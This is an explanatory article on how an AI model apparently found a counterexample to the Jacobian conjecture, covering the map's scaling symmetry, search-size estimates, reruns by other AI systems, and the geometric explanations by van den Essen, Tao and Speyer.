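Multiplied out, the map has whole-number coefficients between −3 and 12. Someone who knew this range in advance would have 16 choices for each of 239 coefficients, which gives about 10²⁸⁸ possible maps. Knowing that exactly 16 of them are nonzero would still leave about 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion maps a second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10²⁷.

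More generally, a random guess is unlikely to be a counterexample. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* proves that, for any choice of degrees, the counterexamples lie in a negligible part of the space of all maps. The proof uses the highest-degree terms of each output. In a typical map, these terms are all zero only at the origin. In Alpöge's map they are x³y³z, 3x³y²z and −x³z, which are all zero wherever x or z is zero.

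A system with more conditions than unknowns usually has no solutions, but this one has many, because chains of simple steps such as (x + y², y) satisfy it. These chains are invertible, so a program that solved the equations instead of guessing coefficients would need some way to avoid them.

### The scaling symmetry

Alpöge's map has a scaling symmetry. Multiplying x by t, y by 1/t and z by 1/t² multiplies the outputs by 1/t², 1/t and t. In *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture*, Shaska (2026) studies maps of this type in general and credits others with noticing the symmetry earlier.

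The products u = xy and v = x²z do not change under this scaling. Multiplying F₁ by x² and F₂ by x, and dividing F₃ by x, gives three polynomials in u and v alone:

A = (1 + u)³v + u²(1 + u)(4 + 3u)

B = u + 3(1 + u)²v + 3u²(4 + 3u)

C = 2 − 3u − v

The map is therefore (A/x², B/x, xC). Any other map with the same symmetry also has this form, with different polynomials A, B and C.

The determinant simplifies too. Write A_u and A_v for the partial derivatives of A, and similarly for B and C. By the chain rule, the derivatives of A/x² with respect to x, y and z are

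−2A/x³ + yA_u/x² + 2zA_v/x, A_u/x and A_v.

Subtracting y/x times the second column of the table, and 2z/x times the third, from the first column leaves the determinant unchanged. It removes everything from the first column except the terms that contain A, B and C themselves. The rows are now

(−2A/x³, A_u/x, A_v)

(−B/x², B_u, xB_v)

(C, x²C_u, x³C_v)

Multiplying these rows by x², x and 1/x multiplies the determinant by x². The columns then have common factors of 1/x, x and x², and taking those out divides it by x² again. All the powers of x cancel, so the Jacobian determinant equals the determinant of

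(−2A, A_u, A_v)

(−B, B_u, B_v)

(C, C_u, C_v)

This argument divides by x, but both sides are polynomials, so the result also holds where x = 0.

At u = 1 and v = 0, for example, the rows are (−28, 41, 8), (−22, 52, 12) and (−1, −3, −1). Expanding along the top row gives a determinant of 448 − 1394 + 944 = −2, as expected.

### How much is left to search

Assuming the symmetry removes most of the coefficients. Under the same degree limits of 7, 6 and 4, F₁ can have only 10 terms, F₂ only 7 and F₃ only 3, which leaves 20 unknown coefficients. The determinant is a polynomial in u and v, and only 24 monomials in u and v have degree 14 or less in x, y and z. For the determinant to be constant, the coefficients of the 23 nonconstant monomials must be zero, which gives at most 23 conditions. Two of these, for u⁷ and u⁴v², hold whatever the map's coefficients are.

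| Assumed form of the map | Unknown coefficients | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs of degree at most 7 | 360 | 1,329 |
| Outputs of degree at most 7, 6 and 4 | 239 | 679 |
| The same degrees and the scaling symmetry | 20 | 21 |

Shaska gets 25 unknowns and 27 equations because he limits the degrees of A, B and C in u and v, which allows a few more terms. By either count there are slightly more conditions than unknowns, so it is still surprising that a solution exists. But a computer can handle a system of this size.

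The symmetry also makes the unwanted invertible maps easy to exclude. Shaska proves that a map of this form with constant non-zero determinant is a counterexample whenever C is not constant. If such a map had a polynomial inverse, x and C would both be non-constant polynomials in the three outputs, so their product would have degree at least two in those outputs. But their product is the third output, which has degree one. A search can therefore skip maps with constant C and need not check for colliding points until the end.

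Shaska recommends choosing B and C first. The determinant is then linear in the coefficients of A, so elementary linear algebra is enough to find A or show that none exists. The same method works for maps without the symmetry, but it would require guessing the 119 coefficients of two outputs.

With the symmetry, B and C have ten coefficients between them. Rescaling the variables and outputs turns C into 1 + u + v, provided none of its coefficients is zero, and makes the coefficient of u in B equal to 1. That leaves six numbers to guess. For Alpöge's map, this rescaling gives

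B = u + 9v − 8u² − 12uv + 4u³ + 4u²v

with no v² term, so the six numbers are 9, −8, −12, 0, 4 and 4. Trying every whole number from −12 to 12 in each position would mean about 244 million small linear systems. At ten thousand a second, a computer would finish in under seven hours.

This estimate is generous because it takes the symmetry, the degrees and the range from the known answer. A searcher without that knowledge would also have had to try other combinations, most of them fruitless. But guessing whole numbers is crude. Shaska points out that, for a given symmetry and given degrees, a computer can decide in finitely many steps whether any complex coefficients work.

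### The colliding points

The symmetry also makes the three colliding points easy to find. Every point (0, 0, z) goes to (z, 0, 0), so any point with x ≠ 0 where F₂ and F₃ are both zero, meaning B = C = 0, gives a collision.

Setting C = 0 gives v = 2 − 3u. Substituting this into B cancels the higher powers and leaves 6 + 4u, which is zero when u = −3/2. Then v = 13/2 and A = −1/4, so F₁ = −1/(4x²). Taking x = 1 and x = −1 gives the points (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map sends both of these points, and also (0, 0, −1/4), to (−1/4, 0, 0).

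The scaling with t = −1 is the sign change that swaps the points with x = 1 and x = −1. Other values of t send the three points to other colliding triples, so the map has infinitely many of them.

### Which symmetry to assume

Someone starting from nothing would still have to choose the scaling. Shaska shows that some choices cannot give a counterexample. If x, y and z all scale by positive powers of t, or all by negative powers, a map with constant non-zero determinant is always invertible. In two variables, the same is true for every choice of powers. The smallest case left to search is therefore three variables with powers of both signs.

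The simplest choice there is to multiply x by t and divide both y and z by t. This leads to counterexamples, but only large ones. Kistner and Shaska (2026), in *Orbits and Fields of Definition for Graded Keller Maps*, cite a result that the degrees of A, B and C must then add up to at least 14, whereas Alpöge's add up to 8. The smallest example from their construction has outputs of degree 15, 27 and 3, with coefficients that involve the square root of −15. A search of maps with this symmetry up to degree seven would have found nothing, and could easily have made symmetric maps in general seem not worth pursuing.

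The next scaling to try divides z by t² instead, and it gives Alpöge's map. Kistner and Shaska prove that counterexamples exist for every scaling that multiplies x by t and divides y and z by whole powers of t, if the degrees can be high enough. So a searcher who settled on this type of symmetry would not have needed to guess the exact powers, though other guesses could have made the search much longer. Both papers came out after the announcement, so these theorems were not available to guide a search in July.

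### Earlier computer work

Mathematicians had been using computers on the conjecture for years, but most of the documented work assumed forms that Alpöge's map does not fit. It usually started from the reduction to degree 3, which, as Gao recalls, leaves only maps that add terms of degree exactly 3 to the variables. Ludwik Drużkowski narrowed this further, to maps that add the cube of a linear expression to each variable.

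De Bondt (2016), in *Computations of Keller maps over fields with 1/6*, used the algebra program Maple to help classify maps of the first type in up to four variables. He also classified maps with added terms of degree exactly 4 in up to three variables. The classification would have exposed any counterexample in its range, though that was not its purpose. His results imply, for instance, that every map he classified with three variables and added terms of degree 3 is invertible. Alpöge's map is outside this range because its first output has a term of every degree from 1 to 7.

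*Some approaches toward the Jacobian conjecture* (2015) reports calculations with Gröbner bases, a standard way to rewrite a system of polynomial equations as an equivalent one that is easier to solve. Some of these calculations concerned maps of Drużkowski's type. One calculation in four variables was too large for a personal computer and took 9,911 seconds on a supercomputer. Another, in five variables, took 15,641 seconds. These run times suggest that using this method to solve the full system for Alpöge's degrees, with 239 unknowns and no symmetry, would have been hopeless.

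The reductions add variables, so they were much better suited to proving the conjecture than to finding a short counterexample. De Bondt's 2026 counterexample of Drużkowski's type has 90 variables. Smaller ones may exist, but the calculations in four or five variables probably used far too few to find one.

Other work concerned two variables. *Frameworks for two-dimensional Keller maps* (Borisov, 2019) describes possible geometric structures for a counterexample, each with a large system of equations whose solution would give the map. Any two-variable counterexample must have degree above 100, and a pair of polynomials of degree 101 has more than 10,000 coefficients. Anyone guided by this case would have expected a counterexample to be enormous. Someone may have tried the scaling symmetry in three variables and stopped too early, or never published the attempt.

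### Did Fable search this way?

Fable could have written a program for the symmetric search, and an ordinary computer could have run it. But the map's symmetry is weak evidence that Fable assumed it, because the same symmetry can arise without being assumed. Van den Essen began his reconstruction with the two-variable polynomial x + x²y and took x + x²y + x³z as its simplest extension to three variables. The extension equals x(1 + u + v), so it already has the scaling symmetry, although he says he chose it for its simplicity. He ended up with Alpöge's map, apart from constant factors in the variables and outputs. The geometric construction that Gao describes also leads to this map.

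Kistner and Shaska use a further theorem in their paper to conclude that the symmetric form, with Shaska's limits on the degrees, has only one solution up to changes of coordinates. If they are right, a program working through millions of linear systems and a mathematician reasoning from geometry would arrive at essentially the same three polynomials, and nobody could tell from the polynomials which had found them.

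## What happened when other people had AI systems search for it again?

Twenty-five hours after Alpöge's post, the Chinese AI outlet 新智元 reported in *让张益唐苦熬7年的雅可比猜想，Fable 5竟一夜推翻证伪* (2026) that a second AI system had reached essentially the same map. Aaron Lou, a researcher at OpenAI, had given the problem to an internal version of Codex, the company's coding agent, without web search. According to the article, Codex derived the counterexample from scratch and wrote out its strategy, a proof and a derivation that others could follow. If Lou began after seeing the post, the run took at most 25 hours.

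### Lou's run with Codex

The article sums up the derivation in a few words, as going from the factorisation of cubics to a change of affine coordinates. Tao begins his own explanation of the map with cubics too. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways. For example,

z³ − z = z(z² − 1) = (z − 1)(z² + z) = (z + 1)(z² − z)

Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore sends several pairs to the same cubic, which is half of what a counterexample needs. But a pair has five coefficients and a cubic has four, while the counterexample has three inputs and three outputs. This route therefore requires restricting the pairs to ones described by three free numbers, then finding polynomial formulas that convert between those numbers and the coefficients. The change of coordinates in Codex's derivation presumably does this.

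Codex is unlikely to have learned the map in training, because the map had been public for a day at most. Finding the same map is not suspicious either if Kistner and Shaska are right that the symmetric form has only one solution of this size.

What Lou told Codex at the start matters more. Without web search, Codex couldn't look up the post, but the prompt could still have revealed parts of the result. By then anyone on X could see that the conjecture was false, that three variables were enough for a counterexample, and that its outputs had degree seven or less. If Lou only asked Codex to settle the conjecture, the run was close to an independent discovery. If he passed on all three facts, Codex had a much smaller problem to solve, though still a hard one. 新智元 concludes that AI now has real mathematical creativity rather than surface imitation, and the run supports that conclusion much more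 strongly if Lou left those facts out.

The phrase "internal version" is also ambiguous, since it could mean an unreleased model or a released model inside an unreleased program. One online commenter wrote that Lou, when asked, said only that the program should be the standard commercial one. An OpenAI customer using the same prompt might therefore have had less success.

### The hints in the clean-room experiment

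The help the model had is easier to see in SonOfLilit's experiment, where one copy of Fable knew the answer and wrote instructions for another. SonOfLilit summarised the ideas behind the instructions in four points, three of which only specify where to search: three variables, three inputs per output, and no reductions to degree 3.

A well-read specialist could have come up with these three before July, given the published doubts about the conjecture in three or more variables. L. Andrew Campbell's 1973 theorem rules out maps with two inputs per output, so three inputs per output is the smallest number left to try. SonOfLilit mistakenly credits Euler with that result.

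The remaining hint is to build the map by composing two steps whose Jacobian determinants are x and c/x, where c is a constant. By the chain rule, the determinant of the composed map is x · c/x = c wherever x is not zero.

Alpöge's map does come apart in this way. The first step replaces y with s = 1 + xy and leaves x and z alone, so its determinant is x. The second step sends (x, s, z) to

G₁ = s³z + s(s − 1)²(1 + 3s)/x²

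G₂ = 3xs²z + (s − 1)/x + 3(s − 1)²(1 + 3s)/x

G₃ = 5x − 3xs − x³z

and has determinant −2/x. On its own, the second step makes no sense where x = 0, because it divides by x. But s − 1 equals xy, so after the first step every denominator cancels and only polynomials remain. Their determinant is −2 wherever x is not zero, and a polynomial with that property equals −2 everywhere. As SonOfLilit notes, this trick is where the factor 1 + xy comes from.

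In Monash Lens, Lee suggested that the difficulty lay in finding a good route through an enormous space of possible maps. The hint about two steps gives much of that route, though the second copy of Fable still had to find the formulas for the second step. The copy that wrote the instructions had the finished map, so the hint is hard to separate from the answer. Every correction that copy made after a failed run also carried some information about the answer, even if it contained no formula.

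Fable may have needed less help than it got. SonOfLilit stopped when it was time to sleep and says further simplification was possible, but thought the four-point summary was probably too short for Fable to succeed consistently without a good program around it.

### Failed attempts

The same commenter who described Lou's answer wrote that the public GPT-5.6 Pro had failed six times to disprove the conjecture, even with hints. This report is second-hand, and the hints may have been worse than SonOfLilit's. Codex may have done better because it had a stronger internal model, a more informative prompt or more computing time.

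Six failures don't show that the task was beyond the model. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would fail six times in a row slightly more than half the time, and one that succeeds in four out of ten would still do so about 5% of the time. Lou's single success is just as hard to interpret, because it may have been his first try or the best of many.

A search can also fail after it reaches the right map. In *jacobian conjecture* (2026), the test of 14 models, five models rejected the map after making an algebra mistake. If one of them had found the map in its own search without running code, it would probably have made the same mistake and moved on.

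One user's copy of GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out that the map had both necessary properties, but concluded that the formula probably contained a copying error because the conjecture was still supposed to be open.

### What it helps to know in advance

A model that has been told the conjecture is false has no reason to throw away a correct answer like this. The information also helps earlier in the search, because the model can put all its effort into finding a counterexample instead of a proof and has less reason to give up.

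Suppose a searcher starts out believing there is an even chance that a small counterexample exists. After searching half of the plausible places and finding nothing, the searcher should lower that chance to one in three, and after nine tenths of them, to one in eleven. Most people would have stopped by then. Someone who knows that a small counterexample exists can be more confident after each failure that it lies in the places that remain.

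Unlike Alpöge, the people who reran the search knew that a counterexample existed. Knowing its size may have helped them even more, since the post had shown that a counterexample could fit in a short message. A commenter recalled meeting a postdoc about ten years earlier who was searching for one among polynomials in about 16 variables, each with between 80 and 700 terms. The commenter warned that the details might be unreliable, but anyone searching among polynomials that large would have been looking in the wrong place.

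In a parallel human case, van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, found his elementary route to a counterexample only after seeing Alpöge's. He had the map itself to aim for, which is a much bigger advantage than knowing that the conjecture is false.

A related problem comes closer to isolating the effect of that knowledge. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture concerns the average values of polynomials whose variables are independent random numbers from a bell curve. It says that if a polynomial P and all its powers average to zero, then for any polynomial Q, the average of Pᵐ · Q is also zero once m is large enough. In 2017 Harm Derksen, van den Essen and Wenhua Zhao published a proof that the Jacobian conjecture would follow if this held for every number of variables. Alpöge's map therefore implies that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture is false for some number of variables,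 but it doesn't show how many.

*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved, and asked whether the Gaussian moments conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. ChatGPT found one in four variables with no further human input. Fable was then given this example and found another in three variables.

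In this case nobody had an explicit counterexample, so the prompt could not give away its construction. The model had only the information that a counterexample had to exist and that a small one was worth looking for. We can't tell how much that information helped, because the paper describes no run without it, and the Gaussian problem may simply be easier. But this was apparently the same public model that reportedly failed six times on the Jacobian conjecture, or a close relative, so its success is at least evidence that such models can find short counterexamples once they have reason to look for them.

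One anecdote suggests the opposite effect. A user gave a model a disguised version of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The user said the model found interesting things until it recognised the problem, and then only listed reasons why nothing would work.

This matters for the July session because someone can write in a prompt that a conjecture is false without knowing that it is. Alpöge could have given Fable much of the same help by asking for a counterexample as though one certainly existed. There is no evidence that he did, but it would fit with the encouragement mentioned in Anthropic's footnote. He could also have guessed that three variables were enough.

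### Does a written derivation show how the model searched?

Codex's derivation leads to the map, but Codex may not have found the map that way. It could have found the polynomials by solving equations, identified their structure and then written an account that starts from cubics. Current models seem to identify this structure fairly easily. Two users gave the finished map to chatbots, one to GPT and the other to Claude, and both got back descriptions in terms of cubics with one root singled out. A log of the code Codex ran would be better evidence, because it would show whether Codex made a long series of attempts to solve for coefficients or did a few calculations with cubics.

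j2kun, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, linked to a conversation in which Claude said the starting point for the July map was "almost certainly" an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin. That example, which j2kun dates to 1999, uses ratios of polynomials, so it is undefined where a denominator is zero and is not a counterexample. The idea is plausible, because the two steps in SonOfLilit's hint also involve a division that later cancels. But another commenter, citing Tao, pointed out that there is still a gap between Vitushkin's construction and a true counterexample.

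Claude's "almost certainly" was an inference from the formula that anyone else could have made. In a passage that a commenter quotes, Claude calls the map "something I did and can't remember doing". Such inferences can be badly wrong. When another user showed the map to Qwen 3.6, a smaller Chinese model, it replied that someone named Shestakov had already found a counterexample in 2004. Ivan Shestakov and Ualbai Umirbaev did publish a proof that year, but it showed that some invertible polynomial maps in three variables are not chains of simple steps.

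SonOfLilit's successful run doesn't solve this problem, because Anthropic hides its chain of thought too. Even the full chain of thought would mainly have shown how Fable uses those particular hints.

A more informative rerun would use the version of Fable that was public in July, without web access, and ask it many times to prove or disprove the conjecture. The experimenter could then add one fact at a time, first that the conjecture is false, then that three variables are enough, then the degrees of the polynomials, and count the successes at each stage. This would show how much help Fable needed, and so how much Alpöge is likely to have given it. But the experiment will only work while that version is still available, because a model trained on text from after July 2026 could recall the answer.

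## Which mathematical ideas lead to the map?

Since the announcement, mathematicians have worked out two main routes to the map, neither of which needs a large search. One uses only partial derivatives and small systems of equations. The other starts from the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear and a quadratic factor. Everyone who worked on these routes had already seen the map. The routes show which ideas would have been enough to find it, but not whether Fable used any of them.

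### Starting from an output that factors

Van den Essen wanted to see how someone could have found the map without AI. He started from a phone call in which his former student Stefan Maubach remarked that the third output of Alpöge's map could not belong to an invertible map. That output equals x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and Shaska's argument about degrees shows that no output of an invertible polynomial map can be factored like this, whether or not the map has the scaling symmetry. So any polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant and an output that factors like this is a counterexample.

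Not every polynomial that factors can be an output of such a map. Expanding the determinant along that output's row writes a non-zero constant as a combination of the output's partial derivatives, with polynomials as multipliers. The simplest polynomial that factors and allows this is x + x²y = x(1 + xy). Its partial derivatives are 1 + 2xy and x², and

(1 − 2xy)(1 + 2xy) + 4y²·x² = 1

A two-variable counterexample cannot have x + x²y as one of its outputs. A 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus implies that a two-variable map with constant non-zero determinant is invertible if one of its outputs has prime degree, and x + x²y has degree 3. Van den Essen therefore added a term with a third variable. Adding xz fails because all the partial derivatives are then zero where x = 0 and z = −1. Adding x²z only replaces y with y + z in the old polynomial. That left x + x²y + x³z.

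### Solving for the other two outputs

Van den Essen assumed that the other outputs have the form F₁ = a + bz and F₂ = c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y. The determinant is then quadratic in z. Its z² and z coefficients must be zero, and the remaining term must be a non-zero constant.

The z² coefficient vanishes if b = s³ and d = xs², where s can be any polynomial in x and y. For the z coefficient to vanish too, x must divide s⁴ times the derivative of s with respect to y. If x does not divide s, then s must be a constant plus a multiple of x. Van den Essen took the simplest interesting case, s = 1 + λxy, where λ is a number still to be found.

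He then tried a = y²(p₂s² + p₁s) and c = y(q₂s² + q₁s + q₀). Setting the z coefficient to zero determines q₀, q₁ and q₂ in terms of λ, p₁ and p₂, which are then the only unknowns.

What is left of the determinant is a polynomial in s of degree at most six. Its s⁶ coefficient vanishes only if p₂ = λ, and its s coefficient vanishes if p₁ = λ²/4 + λ/2. A constant must also have the same value at s = 0 and s = 1, which gives 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. This is (3λ + 2)² = 0, so λ = −2/3. With s = 1 − (2/3)xy, the map is

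F₁ = s³z − (2/9)y²s(1 + 3s)

F₂ = xs²z + y(s² − (2/3)s − 2/9)

F₃ = x + x²y + x³z

and its determinant is −1/9. Six coefficients had to vanish, and van den Essen had only three numbers left to choose. He checks that everything cancels but doesn't explain why, so this route still involves some luck.

To get this map from Alpöge's, replace x, y and z with x/2, −4y/3 and −8z, then multiply the first output by −1/8 and the second by −1/12. The third output becomes

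2(x/2) − 3(x/2)²(−4y/3) − (x/2)³(−8z) = x + x²y + x³z

and 1 + xy becomes 1 − (2/3)xy. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova call van den Essen's construction "very beautiful" and describe the result as a new counterexample. Van den Essen himself says that it is essentially Alpöge's.

The calculations are short, and a model that could run a computer algebra program would have done them easily. It is harder to say how obvious the choices would have been in advance. Van den Essen describes each one as the simplest available, but he knew that all three of Alpöge's outputs are linear in z and that the third has the form he was trying. Without that knowledge, he might have given up or tried something else. He had assumed that x + x²y itself was too much to hope for as an output in three variables, but replacing y with y − xz in his finished map turns its third output into exactly x + x²y.

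### Splitting a cubic into two factors

The geometric explanation appeared much sooner, on 20 July, when Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral fellow at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, posted it in a comment on X. Jiang also found it using AI, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026). Over the next few days several mathematicians, including David Speyer, Tao and van Dobben de Bruyn, explained it in more detail.

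Tao multiplies a linear polynomial L = aT + b by a quadratic one, Q = cT² + dT + e. The product is

acT³ + (ad + bc)T² + (ae + bd)T + be

Each output has three inputs because any of the cubic's three roots can be assigned to L. Tao imposes two conditions, which reduce the pair's five coefficients and the cubic's four to three free numbers each.

One condition is a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root. Multiplying L by a nonzero number t and dividing Q by t leaves their product unchanged but multiplies the resultant by t, so the condition picks out one pair from all those that differ only by such a scaling.

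It also makes the map locally invertible. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and L's root is separate from both of Q's, so we can still tell which root belongs to L and recover L and Q. The determinant is therefore never zero, so it must be constant. This makes it much less surprising that the 1,329 coefficients Tao counted all vanish.

The other condition is ad + bc = 1, which fixes the T² coefficient of the product. The remaining three coefficients can be any numbers, so the outputs fill ordinary three-dimensional space.

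The two conditions exclude every pair (L, Q) in which L and Q share a root or their product has no T² term. Any remaining pair can be rescaled in exactly one way to meet both.

### Why what remains is ordinary space

The map is now locally invertible and typically sends three inputs to each output. But the Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose inputs are three freely chosen numbers, and this map's inputs are still five numbers that must satisfy two equations. In general, there is no reason to expect polynomial formulas that convert the solutions of such equations into three free numbers and back.

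Such formulas exist in this case. If a is not zero, b and c can be anything, and the equations give d = (1 − bc)/a and e = (1 + abd − b²c)/a². If a is zero, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b = c = 1, and d and e can be anything. Either way two numbers are free, so the solutions form a stack of planes, one for each value of a, just as ordinary space does. Tao calls the a = 0 case a "key miracle", since two equations of these degrees could have had as many as six solutions for b and c.

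The planes also have to fit together at a = 0, where the formulas for d and e break down. Tao found coordinates in which the divisions come out exactly. With z rescaled to match Alpöge's map, they are

a = x

b = 1 + xy

c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z

d = (1/2)y(1 + 3xy) + (1/2)xz(1 + xy)

e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy)

Every choice of x, y and z gives a solution, and polynomial formulas recover x, y and z from the solution. For example, y = 2bd − ae.

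The outputs of Alpöge's map are the three free coefficients of the cubic, with the second and third doubled: F₁ = be, F₂ = 2(ae + bd) and F₃ = 2ac. The repeated factor 1 + xy in his formulas is the constant term of L.

The three points in Alpöge's post all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which stands for the polynomial T² − 1/4. Each point corresponds to a different way of splitting this polynomial.

| Point (x, y, z) | L | Q |
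|---|---|---|
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | T − 1/2 | T + 1/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −T − 1/2 | −T + 1/2 |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | T² − 1/4 |

The T³ coefficient of this polynomial is zero, so geometers count it as a cubic with one root at infinity. In the last row, L takes that root.

### Choosing the right coefficient

If the T³ coefficient were fixed at 1 instead, as mathematicians usually do with a leading coefficient, the remaining pairs would not form ordinary complex space. Then ac = 1, so a is never zero but still varies, whereas a polynomial that is never zero on ordinary complex space must be constant.

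Tao shows that, up to changes of coordinates, there are only three kinds of condition to try: fixing the T³ coefficient, fixing the T² coefficient, and fixing the sum of the T³ coefficient and the constant term. Only the second kind works. Tao checked this by calculation but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

Van Dobben de Bruyn gave a geometric reason by proving a general theorem about when removing two pieces of this type leaves ordinary space. Part of the reason comes from counting points after replacing the complex numbers with a finite number system of q elements, such as the remainders on division by a large prime q. Ordinary three-dimensional space then has q³ points.

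L has q + 1 possible roots, including infinity. For each of them there are q² + q + 1 quadratics, ignoring scale. Each of the two excluded pieces removes a line of q + 1 quadratics. Two different lines have one point in common, which leaves q² − q quadratics, while two identical lines leave q². If the lines coincide for exactly one root of L, the total is

q(q² − q) + q² = q³

as it should be for ordinary space. If they never coincide, the total is only q³ − q. When the T² coefficient is the one that is fixed, the lines coincide exactly once, for the root at infinity. A matching count is not a proof, but van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem shows that the remainder really is ordinary space. He used no AI for the paper.

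This route involves far fewer choices than a search through coefficients. Someone who thought of splitting cubics would have only three kinds of condition to try. The hard parts are thinking of splitting cubics and then recognising ordinary space when two equations in five unknowns describe it.

Jiang's post shows that an AI system could connect the finished map with cubics within a day, and Codex's derivation reportedly starts from cubics too. Fable may have had the same idea, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The factor 1 + xy in Alpöge's formulas does not help decide whether it did, because van den Essen's route also produces that factor.

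### Speyer's tangent lines

Speyer described the map in terms of tangent lines to a curve, a picture that Gao explains in detail. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. Some curves have more. Through a typical point (X, Y) pass three tangents to the curve traced by (4w − 3w², w² − w³), if complex numbers are allowed. They touch the curve at the values of w for which

w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y = 0

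Now consider the map that takes a tangent line and a position along it, and returns the point of the plane at that position. If γ measures the position, the point is

X = 4w − 3w² + 2γ

Y = w² − w³ + γw

This map typically sends three inputs to each output, but its Jacobian determinant, 2γ, is zero on the curve, where two tangents merge into one.

A third variable makes it possible to cancel the unwanted factor. Let γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = γ(1 + xy). The outputs of Alpöge's map are then Y/(γx)², X/(γx) and γx. These substitutions and divisions introduce further factors of γ and x, which cancel and leave a Jacobian determinant of −2.

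The divisions must also leave polynomials, which restricts the choice of curve. For this one,

X = γ(2 + 4(1 + xy) − 3γ(1 + xy)²)

When x = 0, γ is 2 and the bracket is 2 + 4 − 6 = 0, so the bracket is divisible by x, as required. Y is divisible by (γx)² for a similar reason.

As the output of the new map approaches a place where two tangents merge on the curve, the corresponding inputs go off to infinity instead of merging. Kraus failed to rule out this possibility in his 1884 proof.

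Choosing a tangent line is the same as choosing a root for L. Replacing T with −w/F₃ in Tao's cubic and clearing denominators gives Speyer's equation, with X = F₂F₃ and Y = F₁F₃². The tangent lines describe the same construction but suggest different generalisations.

### Families of further counterexamples

Other curves give other counterexamples. On 20 July, a day after the announcement, A. Gallagher published a construction that gives a three-variable counterexample for every whole number d from 3 upwards, in which a typical output comes from d inputs. Alpöge's map is the case d = 3. In Speyer's picture, increasing d means using a curve of higher degree.

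Gao extended the idea to more variables by replacing the plane curve with a higher-dimensional surface that has a chosen direction at each point. Adding unchanged variables to Gallagher's maps already gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, so Gao had to show that his were different. He proved that three of his four explicit maps in four and five variables are not lower-dimensional maps with an extra variable added, even after polynomial changes of coordinates. The fourth, in five variables, reduces to a new four-variable map. Gao says that the main idea was his, that Fable helped with the proofs and writing, and that Codex helped with checking and revision.

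The cancellation in the determinant of Alpöge's map therefore has a cause, and the same cause produces an infinite family of examples. This makes it easier to believe that Fable found the map by reasoning about some structure. But the structure may still have been hard to find. Mathematicians had studied the conjecture for decades without publishing any member of the family, and Gallagher's construction came only after there was one example to generalise.

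### Was an example by Vitushkin the seed?

Another suggestion, from the Claude conversation that j2kun linked to, is that Fable adapted an older example by Vitushkin. The date j2kun gives matches Vitushkin's 1999 paper on maps of the plane, *Evaluation of the Jacobian of a rational transformation of C^2*. One of Vitushkin's maps has a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant and typically sends two inputs to each output, but it involves division, which makes it undefined along a line.

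The map (x², y/(2x)) has these properties, since its determinant is 2x · 1/(2x) = 1 and it sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, 1/2). It is not a counterexample in two variables because it divides by x and so is not a polynomial map. Tao's and Speyer's explanations of Alpöge's map also involve divisions, but those come out exactly and leave polynomials.

But removing the division from a map like this wouldn't be enough to produce a counterexample, because Campbell's theorem rules out counterexamples that send two inputs to a typical output, however many variables they have. Getting from Vitushkin's map to Alpöge's would mean going from two inputs per output to three, adding a variable and finding substitutions that remove every denominator. Those steps are most of the work, so even if Fable started from Vitushkin's map, it still had to find the main idea.

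Vitushkin also made an older construction that resembles the new map in a different way. Nguyen (1999), in *A remark on Vitushkin's covering*, describes it as a covering of four-dimensional real space, which has the same shape as the complex plane. Like Alpöge's map, it sends three inputs to a typical output. But Vitushkin built it using topology, without polynomials that Fable could have adapted, and Nguyen proved that no polynomial map of the complex plane can behave this way.

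Claude had only the formulas to work from. A commenter replying to j2kun pointed out that no outsider can know whether Fable used Vitushkin's example, and wondered whether it was even in the prompt. The commenter also thought the example was probably in Fable's training data. That is plausible, but the training data must also have covered cubics, resultants and tangent lines, which are in many algebra and geometry textbooks.

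## How did Alpöge share out the credit, and do others agree?

In the post, Alpöge thanked "my close friend akhil for asking about it", meaning Akhil Mathew, and "my other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". Smithsonian Magazine reproduces the thanks to Fable in full.

Alpöge claimed no share for himself and did not describe the work. He did not write that Fable worked alone, and "working" could mean either that the model found the map by itself or that it ran calculations he had designed. His exact wording is not reliable evidence, because calling a program a close friend is a joke.

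Other people's summaries of the announcement are more definite. Li writes that Alpöge said Fable assisted with the construction, which would make Alpöge the main finder. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, he said the map was "discovered using Claude Fable 5". Neither "assisted" nor "discovered" appears in the thanks, though he may have said more in his replies on X.

In November, Alpöge was more specific about credit for the work on the Riemann hypothesis, writing that he had mainly handled the ideas and direction while Claude carried them out. He has apparently published nothing similar about the Jacobian map. His thanks look quite different from an explicit claim that a model worked alone, such as the statement in *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* that ChatGPT produced the four-variable example "without human intervention after the initial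 prompt".

### How others name the finder

When mathematicians sign a paper, it is usually clear whom to credit. In 2026 Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dimitri Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture for the real numbers. The conjecture says, roughly, that any n different numbers have either close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have only 2n − 1 different sums but nearly n² different products. By then AI systems had solved enough problems of this kind that *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, treated the human authorship as the surprise.

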